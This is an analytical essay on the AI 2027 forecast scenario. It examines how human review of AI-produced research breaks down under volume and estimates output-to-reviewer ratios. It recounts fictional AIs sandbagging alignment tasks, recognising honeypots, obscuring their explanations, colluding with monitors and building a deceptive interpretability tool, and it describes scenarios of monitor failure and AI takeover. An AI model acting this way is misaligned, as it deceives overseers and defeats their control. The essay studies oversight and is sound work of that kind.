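# Human review of AI-produced research in AI 2027, compared with rubber-stamping in human organisations

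## AI 2027 and the problem of checking AI research

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, hands more and more of its research to AI systems until its staff can barely follow the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and had meant to continue it to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can). OpenAI later hired him to its policy team. He left in mid-2024 after a public falling-out, according to Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. In the project's launch post, Kokotajlo admits that he "chickened out" in 2021 and stopped at 2026.

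AI 2027 deals in part with who checks the research that AI systems produce, and what the check is worth once the systems produce more than anyone can read. In human organisations, one way review fails is rubber-stamping, which means giving formal approval without the examination that the approval is supposed to certify. The scenario shows staff falling behind, AI systems doing most of the reading and, in one of its two endings, authorities who nearly always accept what an AI system recommends. It does not show OpenBrain's staff signing off work they have not opened. It is natural to infer from these scenes that people in that position would rubber-stamp, but the inference needs an argument.

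### OpenBrain and its agents

AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever company leads the field, so as not to single out a real one. OpenBrain numbers its successive AI systems and runs many copies of each in parallel. Agent-1 mostly helps with coding. Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027, is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and every OpenBrain researcher in effect becomes the manager of a team of AI workers. The company keeps Agent-2 from the public, and only a small group, the silo, knows its full capabilities. According to a footnote, the silo consists of 200 people from OpenBrain and 50 government officials, excluding spies. Of the 200, 140 work on making the systems more capable and 10 work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

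Those ten people make up a good part of OpenBrain's review capacity, the amount of work that its available staff can check properly in a given time. Two months later, the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3. AI 2027 estimates that they match 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed. Earlier systems wrote out their reasoning in English, but Agent-3 reasons in what the scenario calls neuralese, long strings of numbers passed around inside the system, which people cannot read. OpenBrain therefore relies on AI monitors, which read another system's work and report problems to people. Older agents do much of this monitoring.

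Agent-4 follows in September 2027. Each of its 300,000 copies is better at AI research than any human. Its goals differ from those OpenBrain tried to train into it, and it begins to work against the company. The Agent-3 monitors detect signs of this, the alignment researchers write a memo, and someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by creating the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and officials, which has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4.

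AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain, and by 2030 nearly everyone is dead. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying, and the company shuts it down and goes back to systems whose reasoning people can follow. The race ending was written first and is the course AI 2027 treats as most plausible. The slowdown ending was written afterwards, from the same branching point. AI 2027 presents it as a best guess at how people could still keep control from there, and does not recommend it as a plan.

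AI 2027 was meant to be accurate, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it did not claim that the events it describes would all happen in 2027. A note of November 2025 explains that 2027 was the forecasters' modal year at publication, the single most likely one. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when a forecaster thinks that things could take much longer than expected but not much less time. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a system that does everything the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply, was 2030. AI 2027 also describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and every scene in which review breaks down falls in the later, less certain part. The forecasters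 think the progress described for 2027, from a system that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything, could be up to about five times slower or faster.

### Reading a report and checking the work

A reviewer of AI research reads the code to see whether it does what its author claims. The reviewer also checks whether the experiment tested what the report says it tested, mostly by asking what else could have produced the same result. Someone then decides whether to build the change into the next model, run a larger trial that takes a month of computing time, or send the work back. Formal approval is part of this decision, and the person who gives it may not have read the code. Research can therefore receive genuine formal approval even though nobody has read the code or checked the experiment.

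Reading a report can fall far short of checking its result. Suppose an AI agent reports that a new mix of training data makes a model better at mathematics. The model trained on the old mix answered 310 of 500 test questions correctly, and the model trained on the new mix answered 340. The report is a page long, the code runs, and the numbers are true, so a careful reader will find nothing wrong with it.

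Now suppose that 60 of the 500 test questions also appear in the new training data, with their answers. The old model got 30 of those 60 right and the new model got all of them. Both models got 280 of the other 440 right. The entire gain comes from questions the new model had already seen, and the new mix has not made it better at mathematics. The reviewer can discover this only by searching the training data for the test questions and scoring the two groups separately. Reading the report might take her ten minutes and the search a day, and she has to think of the search herself because nothing in the report suggests it is needed.

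Nobody lied in that example, but in the scenario Agent-3 sometimes p-hacks, which means it tries many analyses or experiments and presents the one that happens to look impressive. If it tries 20 changes that have no effect, and counts a result as real when chance alone would produce it one time in 20, the probability that at least one change looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A report on that one experiment would look just like a report on a discovery. The other 19 experiments would reveal the problem, but however slowly the reviewer reads the report, she will see them only if she checks the logs.

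### Three ways in which review fails

Reviewers can run out of time even when they are able to check the work. At the Agent-3 stage of AI 2027, people need several days to double-check one day of the system's work. Most solutions to this kind of shortage involve giving reviewers help. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods in which AI help lets people judge work they could not judge unaided, and OpenBrain's AI monitors are one version of it. However, people show automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output over their own checking or over contrary evidence. When the help comes from the party under review or its associates, the arrangement is delegated review, and the quality of the check depends on that party's honesty.

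A reviewer can also fail to understand the work however much time she has. By the Agent-5 stage of the race ending, OpenBrain's people can read all of the code but cannot follow it. More reviewers with the same abilities would not help, nor would a slower schedule unless someone used the delay to build better tools. This failure depends partly on the guess that leading AI systems will reason in neuralese. AI 2027 reported in 2025 that no leading company was known to have put neuralese into its best models, and said that if the systems that automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, the story would turn out "importantly different and more optimistic".

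Sometimes the reviewer has the time and sees the fault, but the work goes ahead anyway because she does not want to stop it or because nobody has to listen to her. According to *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's people failed to align Agent-3 because they could not tell success from failure well enough and because the decision-makers had "insufficient willingness" to give up performance for safety. The Oversight Committee's vote looks like an example of the second cause. Its members heard the concerned researchers' case, and nothing suggests they were too busy to consider it. They also heard that the evidence was inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, was two months behind.

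One way to tell these failures apart is to ask what would change if the reviewers had twice as many hours. If they would then find the bad result and stop the work, they lacked time. If they would still miss it, they lacked understanding. If they would find it but the work would go ahead anyway, they lacked the will or the power to refuse. Real cases seldom fit only one of these categories, and the committee's vote does not. The evidence against Agent-4 was inconclusive partly because about ten alignment researchers had to assemble it, while the system they were investigating did a year of work every week. With more time, they might have built a case that the committee could not dismiss.

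The comparison with human organisations bears mainly on the shortage of time and how it affects reviewers' willingness to refuse. To refuse, a reviewer usually needs a finding, such as that the test questions were in the training data or that 19 experiments are missing. A reviewer who has had time only for the report has no finding. She can approve at once, or she can hold up the work on a hunch while the queue grows and a colleague asks what exactly is wrong with it. She sees the effects of a delay that afternoon, but the consequences of a wrong approval may never come back to her. If this is right, too much work reduces the number of errors that reviewers catch and also makes it harder for them to refuse when they suspect one. Failures of understanding matter just as much to the scenario's plot, but the remedy for them lies mostly in research on how AI systems work inside, and much less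 in how a company arranges its approvals.

### How the forecast has fared

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario. They put overall progress at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on track.

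The 65 per cent figure depends considerably on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction, as the authors did, gives between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the method. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The authors prefer the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they think is a weaker indicator of progress than direct measures of what the systems can do. That seems reasonable, but 15 predictions are too few to rely heavily on either figure.

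The accuracy of individual predictions varied more than the overall figure suggests. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The research organisation METR measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Progress on that measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they first published, which contained an error.

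The most relevant grade for review is the one for uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up AI research, because it comes closest to measuring how much the systems add to the work that people must check. It is only a rough guide, since useless code also takes time to read. Uplift is behind pace, which the authors now attribute mainly to having set its starting value too high. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its randomised trial, in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed AI tools from early 2025. In a later reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the authors called the low grade arguably unfair, because uplift did rise a good deal during 2025, but from a lower starting point than the scenario assumed. The grading post also cites a survey in which technical staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up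 in coding. The authors take that to mean much less than a twofold speed-up in research as a whole, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

If events moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best people at every kind of thinking) would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 rather than in 2027. The AI Futures Project shifted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. In the same post, it reported still later median forecasts for fully automated coding, with Kokotajlo's at 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s. The group had lengthened its timelines during 2025, and doubted that it could tell with much confidence, even by the end of 2026, whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

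None of these grades covers the scenes about review, which are set in 2027 and later, but one of the comments is relevant to them. The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, while in early 2026 the authors thought the gap between the leading American companies was more like zero to two months. In the story, the main argument against stopping to examine Agent-4 is that OpenBrain has only a two-month lead over a Chinese rival. A real company with a lead of a few weeks would have even less time for review and a stronger reason not to wait for it.

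## What the scenario says about human review, month by month

In the scenario, people start giving up small checks well before OpenBrain's staff lose track of the research. In mid-2025, new AI assistants can order a burrito but ask the user to confirm the purchase. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, most people are reluctant at first to let an assistant buy things unsupervised, but over the next few years they come to allow small purchases automatically because the assistants have become more reliable. This is reasonable for a burrito, since the buyer soon finds out if the order was wrong. OpenBrain's staff later come to trust their research agents in a similar way, although faults in research are much harder to see.

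The order in which things go wrong in the story matters more than individual details, such as the exact month in which staff start working in shifts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described a trade-off between how detailed a claim is and how likely it is to be true. He and his co-authors chose detail, and he thinks specific hypotheses are worth setting out even when a particular one is unlikely.

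### April to August 2027

In April, OpenBrain's safety team is trying to align Agent-3. Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes makes up data. It does this less often as the training goes on, but the team cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Checking its work would help them find out, but people need several days to double-check one day of it. AI 2027 does not specify whether this means the work of one copy or of all 200,000, or how many people do the checking. A box on the alignment plan adds that people can monitor only a small minority of Agent-3's output because it produces so much.

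Weaker AI systems, including Agent-2, take over much of the monitoring. *AI 2027* presents this as a trade-off that keeps the human monitors' workload manageable but widens the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises. One procedure applies when Agent-3 runs an experiment whose calculations Agent-2 cannot follow. Agent-2 asks for the result, wipes Agent-3's memory, and then gives it the same problem in a different form. If the two results differ, Agent-2 reports the discrepancy to a human. This procedure therefore alerts people when Agent-3 contradicts itself, but not when it makes the same mistake both times.

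Agent-3 eventually passes the honesty tests on well-defined machine-learning tasks, where researchers can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones and train it to be honest. On more philosophical questions, it still tells users what they want to hear. The company believes its techniques work well enough in practice and that anyone who objects must prove otherwise. Work therefore goes ahead unless a reviewer finds a problem, and reviewers who can look at only a small part of the output will not find many.

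By June, most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, while others watch the performance figures rise. The best researchers still add something through their planning and their research taste, meaning their skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. But when they propose an idea, they often learn that the AIs tested it in depth three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. They wake each morning to another week's worth of progress, and they work longer and longer hours, in shifts around the clock, to try to keep up. AI 2027 describes them as burning themselves out.

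According to a box attached to the June chapter, the human researchers spend most of their time trying to keep up with the AI-produced research, and removing them would slow the research by 50 per cent. That figure measures speed, and it probably reflects the useful direction the researchers give, since checking results usually slows research, at least in the short run. It is therefore little evidence that human review still matters. AI 2027 gives no estimate of how many errors the researchers catch, and a very low number would fit the story.

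The same box describes how OpenBrain comes to trust Agent-3. The company starts to consult it on strategy, such as how to allocate resources and manage its relationship with the government. Staff are sceptical at first about deferring to it, but become less so as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. Its habit of flattery makes it less helpful where the effects of a decision are hard to evaluate. A manager who has seen it get many small decisions right will presumably rely on it for some of the large ones too, though AI 2027 does not say so.

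In July, OpenBrain gives a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, to outside evaluators one week before its public release. Their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous, because when an evaluator retrains it on biological data, it gives amateurs detailed instructions for making a weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway. This is partly defensible because the model stays on the company's servers and resists attempts to get round its safeguards.

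In August, the President wonders whether the AIs are on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him that it has tested them extensively and that they are fully obedient. But in April the company's attempt to verify Agent-3's alignment was inconclusive, and nothing in the story suggests that later tests settled the question. The President seems to have received a summary that left out this doubt, and as far as the text shows, the summary came from people rather than AIs.

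### September and October 2027

By September, when 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are at work, OpenBrain's people "can barely follow along". AI 2027 compares their relationship with the AIs to OpenBrain's relationship with its board of directors, without elaborating. The comparison implies that people keep the formal authority while the AIs do the work and know what is going on. The text doesn't say that directors approve whatever management proposes, though readers may assume it from what they believe about real boards.

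Agent-3 monitors still check every line of code and report anything suspicious to humans, although a footnote on cost suggests that they could cover only about a tenth of Agent-4's internal processing. Agent-4 is much cleverer than its monitors, and its neuralese is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans. In an appendix to *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is also in charge of testing whether Agent-4 is aligned, partly by using honeypots, staged situations that give a system an apparent chance to misbehave. The honeypots are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's everyday work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well.

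Even so, the monitoring works at the point where the plot depends most on review. Agent-3 discovers that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and AI takeover where it has no reason to think about them. The human researchers receive this evidence, understand it well enough to write their memo, and ask the company to stop using Agent-4. However, AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would catch such scheming in reality.

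The probes also raise false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every warning is false. That gives the less worried executives a defensible reason to continue. The CEO suggests a compromise of more safety training and better monitoring, which would let the work go on at almost full speed, and the Oversight Committee has to choose.

### The race ending

After the 6–4 vote to continue, OpenBrain announces additional safety measures. These amount to editing the document that sets out how the model should behave, retraining the model a little and making some other quick fixes. The warning signs go away, and the leadership is easily convinced that the risk has gone too.

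The safety team keeps looking. It has many copies of Agent-3 that can write and run experiments quickly, so it now has enough labour but lacks judgement, because people cannot rely on Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that trusting Agent-3's research too much was "part of how they got into this mess". This is the closest it comes to blaming the disaster on uncritical acceptance of AI research, and it never shows anyone accepting a particular result. Elsewhere it gives other causes as well. The Agent-3 copies made some attempt to align Agent-4, but failed for much the same reasons as the humans had failed with Agent-3. They also had little training in alignment research and had absorbed the company's optimism about it.

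The weaker AI monitors read most of Agent-4's research and understand only part of it, but they do report some of its false claims as suspicious. When people ask Agent-4 to explain its work, it pretends that the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Some of the research really is beyond human understanding, and the staff have no easy way to tell which parts. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes urgent memos, which add to the many warnings that the company is already ignoring. AI 2027 does not say whether anyone reads them. More time would help a manager who has not read the memos much more than one who has read them and carried on.

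In November, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally. Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 are supposed to monitor it, but Agent-4 is colluding with it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, despite being far less capable than Agent-5, because Agent-3 costs more to run than Agent-5 and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable system. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system. People can still read all the code but don't understand it. They also have a tool, built by Agent-5, that is supposed to reveal what Agent-5 is thinking. The tool returns accurate results in every test, but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. An official could test the tool as thoroughly as anyone knew how and still approve it, so this failure isn't rubber-stamping.

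The Oversight Committee then gives Agent-5 more autonomy. According to AI 2027, this takes little persuasion because the committee decided months ago that things were probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but "authorities almost always accept its recommendations". This is the closest the scenario comes to rubber-stamping. AI 2027 reports only how often officials accept the advice, not whether they examine it first. Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, so officials could hardly check its advice independently, and it seems unlikely that they accept so much of it because they have checked it and found it sound. It is reasonable to infer that their permission is little evidence that the advice is sound, but the scenario does not establish that they sign without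 reading.

One footnote suggests that somebody does read the safety cases for these systems, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the footnote's imagined argument, a critic objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and says he thinks he has found subtly flawed assumptions in them. His opponent replies that the assumptions seem fine and that the critic is refusing to admit he was wrong, and the objection changes nothing.

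By late 2029, some leaders and managers are still pretending to do their jobs. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone, and the Earth fills with data centres and laboratories. Among them are bioengineered human-like creatures, which are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in something like offices, looking at readouts and "excitedly approving of everything". AI 2027 explains that the creatures satisfy some of Agent-4's drives, which its training had built up around doing impressive research and scoring well with evaluators. Many readers will also see a caricature of OpenBrain's staff, which is a fair reading, though the scenario does not claim that the staff behaved like this in 2027.

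### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, which gives people a chance to examine Agent-4 properly. They leave it running at first but lock the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so half a million copies have to message each other in English on Slack, a workplace chat program. People can read these messages, but there are far too many to read them all. The alignment team uses weaker models, which are fast enough to read everything, to look for lies, then trains an AI lie detector on the lies they find. Similar detectors already existed, but the companies ignored them because they had raised so many false alarms.

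OpenBrain also vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies the available expertise by five and reduces groupthink. The researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The versions all resort to the excuse that succeeds in the race ending, that the work is too complicated for humans. This time the questioners are experts, and they follow up on the details. The versions contradict one another because they cannot communicate to agree on a story.

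The team works out from the contradictions that Agent-4 has mostly solved the problem of understanding an AI system's internal workings and has been hiding the solution. This evidence finally persuades OpenBrain's leadership to shut Agent-4 down. AI 2027 remarks that most people would have needed far less. The extra researchers and the change in Agent-4's circumstances both matter a good deal. An expert who could not follow all of the research could still notice that two answers to the same question did not match.

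OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has no neuralese and must reason in English. The company avoids training the written thoughts to look nice, since that could teach the model to hide its real ones. It also adds software that rewords the thoughts, which makes coded messages difficult. For large tasks, it has separate copies of the model make, explain and carry out the plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can generally understand its thinking by reading it, and they would notice any substantial plotting. This design is slower, making AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. It recovers partly because the President has effectively shut down the leading American competitors' projects and had most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

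The staff rely on AI help throughout, and even use Agent-4 to train Safer-1, because people working unaided would have little chance of keeping up. Under the new alignment strategy, AIs do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. The humans read the experiment reports and safety cases, argue with each other and try to find a safe way forward. AI 2027 treats their part as small but essential, because the whole plan assumes that people do not fully trust the AIs. By January 2028, hundreds of researchers have used Safer-1 to develop Safer-2, which is aligned and still readable.

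During this period, the committee starts requiring formal approval from all its members for any change to the document governing the AIs' behaviour. Members, their staff and their AI assistants can also view the logs of every interaction with the models, except those of ordinary consumers. This access is mainly meant to stop any member from secretly using the AIs against the others, and it seems to work, since in March 2028 nobody can get campaign advice in secret. AI 2027 does not describe how carefully members read a change before they sign it.

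People can read their most advanced system's reasoning for only a few months. Safer-3, in use by February 2028, is transparent to Safer-2 but not to humans. The researchers find Safer-3's safety case good enough to let it design a superintelligent successor, Safer-4. By April almost a million superhuman AI researchers are at work, and the human researchers cannot hope to keep up. The safety case for Safer-4 seems sound and the tests look reassuring, but AIs wrote most of both. Some of the team beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

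In the slowdown ending, as in the race ending, people approve a successor they do not understand, on evidence prepared by AI systems, while worrying about a Chinese rival close behind. The outcomes differ because the AI systems in the slowdown ending are honest, and they are honest because people could read Safer-1's thoughts for long enough to correct its training. Human review therefore matters most in the last months of 2027, since everyone afterwards depends on its having been right. AI 2027 acknowledges that this branch makes optimistic technical assumptions.

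DeepCent's overseers get a favourable test result from AI systems, much as OpenBrain's do, but DeepCent's result is wrong. In June 2028, American diplomats tell the Chinese that their model, DeepCent-2, is probably only pretending to be aligned, and offer a set of tests designed by Safer-4. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has effectively been in charge of security at DeepCent's data centres, but the conversation makes no progress. A month later, DeepCent-2 privately admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned.

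### Summaries written by AI systems

For most of the story, people learn about the research from accounts that AI systems write. Once Agent-3 starts to think in neuralese, researchers who want to know its thoughts have to ask it to translate and summarise them, or try to interpret the neuralese themselves with limited tools. In June, OpenBrain's AIs run huge numbers of small experiments every day, and the results go "up the chain". AI 2027 likens these AIs to a corporation with subdivisions and managers. If the managers condense what they receive, as human managers do, a result has passed through several summaries before a person sees it.

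The most polished summaries appear in the slowdown ending, in February 2028. The 400,000 copies of Safer-3 always have research reports ready, with executive summaries, on the 100 questions they think people are most likely to ask. They can write a new report 100 times faster than the best human analysts. The CEO runs most of his decisions past Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. When they ask it how to proceed, it sets out several strategies, and the President consults his advisers and the committee before choosing to race China. Safer-3 drew up the options, though the President makes a real choice among them and nothing suggests that Safer-3 pushes him towards the one he picks.

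AI 2027 never shows a person approving work on the basis of a summary. Such approvals probably happen all the time, since the staff can look at only a small part of the output and the research does not stop. The summaries would then need to be trustworthy, but Agent-3 is honest only about things that its training process can verify. A single test score is much easier to verify than a claim about what a thousand experiments show together, which is the kind of claim busy readers want most.

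Even an honest summary of the earlier report on training data would leave out the overlap with the test questions, because the report did not mention it. Somebody would have to examine the work behind the report to find the overlap, and OpenBrain's researchers are already struggling to keep up with the reports themselves.

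## The argument that volume alone defeats human review

Suppose the reviewers at an AI company need three days to check what its AI systems produce in one. After 30 days, they have checked ten days' output, and the other twenty days' output would take another 60 days to check even if the systems stopped. If the systems continue, the backlog grows by two-thirds of a day's output every day. On day 30 the reviewers are finishing the results from day 10, and by then the systems may have built twenty days of further research on them.

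The reviewers in this example fall behind even if they are expert, honest, determined to check everything and under no pressure from above. With twice as many reviewers, ten days' output would still be waiting after 30 days, and the queue would still be growing. It would stop growing only if the company tripled its reviewers while the systems produced no more than before. That would be hard to achieve, because a company can add copies of an AI system as fast as it can get chips, while an expert reviewer takes years to train.

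*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that review continues in name only once the volume of material persistently exceeds the capacity to review it. The argument has three conditions: reviewers or their organisations answer for errors that are discovered, review capacity grows slowly, and an open population of submitters can easily produce more. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about academic peer review, calling collapse "a mathematical inevitability" if human capacity stays fixed while the number of claims rises. It proposes that AI do part of the checking, such as running the code, so the predicted collapse applies to reviewers working without AI.

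OpenBrain plausibly meets the first two conditions in *Flow-by-Flow*, but it has no open population of submitters. A scientific conference cannot stop strangers from sending it papers, whereas OpenBrain decides how many copies of Agent-3 to run and could run fewer, whether or not a real company would. The paper also cites an estimate that 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI. It adds that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented and the reviewers had missed. These figures don't show that the reviewers were overloaded, because reviewers who had the time but didn't bother would produce similar ones.

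### Counting the words

The figures in *AI 2027* allow a rough estimate of how much more Agent-3 produces than people could read. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed, which *AI 2027* puts at 10 words a second. Each copy therefore produces 300 words a second, and together they produce about 5.2 trillion words a day, or the equivalent, since much of the thinking is in neuralese. If the 200 OpenBrain researchers in the silo each read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, they could read 24 million words a day, so the copies produce about 216,000 times as much as the researchers could read.

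The inputs are guesses, though they are reasonably consistent. In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, Dean (2025) equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which implies the same 10 words a second for a person. For the first quarter of 2027, he expects 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, or about 6 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. Dean warns that this part of his forecast depends heavily on the rapid progress the scenario assumes.

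The staff figure is also two months older than the figure for copies, because Kokotajlo and Lifland give the silo's membership in a note on January and Agent-3 appears in March. Even if the silo had grown tenfold by then, the ratio would still be more than 21,000 to 1. The figure of 200 is arguably too generous, since most of those people have other jobs. Counting only the 35 who work on alignment or on security, monitoring and control raises the ratio to about 1.2 million to 1.

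Lermen's June 2026 preprint, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gets a smaller figure without using the scenario. It assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand researchers who each read for 40 hours a week get through about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week, so the gap is about 10,000 to 1. The token rate is one that Nvidia reported for a particular model on its Blackwell chips. Research agents might well be slower, but at a tenth of the speed the gap would still be 1,000 to 1.

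Lermen then assumes that the number of agents grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, which has doubled about every seven months since 2022, while the number of readers stays at 1,000. The gap widens about a hundredfold over the four years to September 2030, to a factor of about a million. He leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would widen it further.

Lermen concludes that oversight will need ever greater compression. To keep reviewers informed about the agents' work, an automated system has to condense the record by roughly the same factor before anyone sees it. At 10,000 to 1, a 250-word page stands in for 2.5 million words, or about 25 novels. By 2030 it would stand in for about 2,500 novels. Such a page can report that a new mix of training data raised a test score, but it probably has no room to mention that 60 of the test questions were in the training data, unless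 the system that writes the page has identified this as important. He points out that people would need a reliable, aligned system for this job, and that producing one is itself a goal of alignment research.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a position paper for the ICML conference, projects that the gap between scientific output and people's ability to verify it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. Mo assumes that human capacity to verify stays constant and extrapolates from METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months, and more recently every four. Over five years, that is about eight doublings at the slower rate and 15 at the faster one. But doing longer tasks does not necessarily mean producing more results, since an agent that moves from one-hour tasks to eight-hour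 tasks may produce one large result where it used to produce eight small ones.

The blogger elmerdata, in *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?*, repeats Mo's projected range and says the exact numbers are speculative but the direction is not. That is fair, but the post also mentions a 10,000-fold increase in scientific output, which METR's trend does not support.

Mo also argues from volume alone, attributing the bottleneck to capacity rather than incentives. In Mo's example, an AI system suggests 10,000 variants of a compound to a biology laboratory, and 1 per cent of them look good only because of quirks in the data. The staff cannot review 10,000 suggestions, so they waste months on the bad ones. Mo expects people to accept AI results "because we cannot check them, not because they are correct". The paper claims that such waste is already happening, but names no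 laboratory where it has.

### What a reviewer has to read

Most of the tokens in these estimates are working notes. On the same assumptions, nobody could read a human colleague's every thought either. A person who thinks 10 words a second gets through 288,000 words in an eight-hour day, more than twice what a colleague can read in that time. Laboratories with 1,000 researchers still catch some of their mistakes, even though a director who did nothing but read could read only one word for every 2,400 her researchers thought.

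The director can keep up because other people have already checked and condensed most of what reaches her. Mo argues that this works among humans because she can question her colleagues, who have careers and reputations to lose, whereas an AI agent has neither and its account of its own reasoning may be wrong. This difference is serious, but it concerns how far the director can trust what she reads, and it would apply just as much if she supervised only ten agents.

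Counting only the AI's answers, and not its reasoning, narrows the gap considerably. In a rough estimate of how OpenAI's staff used AI models in 2024, Dean assumed about eight tokens of reasoning for each token of answer. If the same were true of Agent-3, the ratio would fall from 216,000:1 to roughly 25,000:1.

A reviewer does sometimes need the notes. Mo describes an evaluation of two automated research systems, which found that the systems chose flattering benchmarks, let test data leak into training data and picked out their best results afterwards. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them. One copy of Agent-3 produces about 26 million words of thinking in a day, which would take one person 216 working days to read. But a reviewer can usually search a log instead of reading it all. To catch p-hacking, for instance,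 she only has to count the experiments, provided the log lists them all.

Many experiments also need no decision from anyone. Mo mentions that the AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories can test. But a biologist has to test only the few she plans to rely on. An AI company likewise has to decide what goes into its next model and which large experiments deserve computing time, and its chips limit how many of those experiments it can run.

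This limit appears in the scenario. In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies speed up its progress on algorithms only fourfold. The speed-up reaches tenfold in June and about fiftyfold in September, when a shortage of computing power for experiments is slowing the work heavily. Suppose that OpenBrain's researchers used to spend a fifth of their time checking each other's work. Now that the AIs do the coding, they could spend all their time checking, which would multiply their review capacity by five. That would be enough in March, but only half of what they needed in June and a tenth in September. Progress is a crude stand-in for the number of results that need checking, since a bad result adds no progress but still takes time to catch. Even so, this estimate has people falling behind around June, when the scenario has them working in shifts to keep up, and by a factor of two rather than 200,000.

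### Finished work

Another way to estimate the gap is to count how long people would take to check the finished work. In the scenario, double-checking one day of Agent-3's work takes several days. This figure most plausibly refers to a single copy. A copy running at 30 times human speed does about a month's work in a day, and three days is a reasonable time to check that much. If the figure covered all 200,000 copies, the silo's 200 researchers would be checking, in a few days, work that would take one person more than 16,000 years to do.

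If each copy's daily work takes three days to check, the copies create 600,000 days of checking every day. The 200 researchers can do only 200 days of checking per day, so they cover one part in 3,000. The share is somewhat higher using an estimate from the scenario's notes, where Kokotajlo and Lifland say that each superhuman coder uses about eight copies of Agent-3 on average. If those eight copies together produce one piece of work, and it takes the same three days to check, the researchers cover one part in 375.

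The 200 people could not read enough to choose for themselves which work to check. A 250-word summary of each copy's daily work would come to 50 million words a day, about twice what they could read if they did nothing else. They could check a random sample, which would tell them roughly how common faults are but not where the rest are, or they could let AI monitors pick out the suspicious cases. Either way, they would never see most of the finished work, even in summary.

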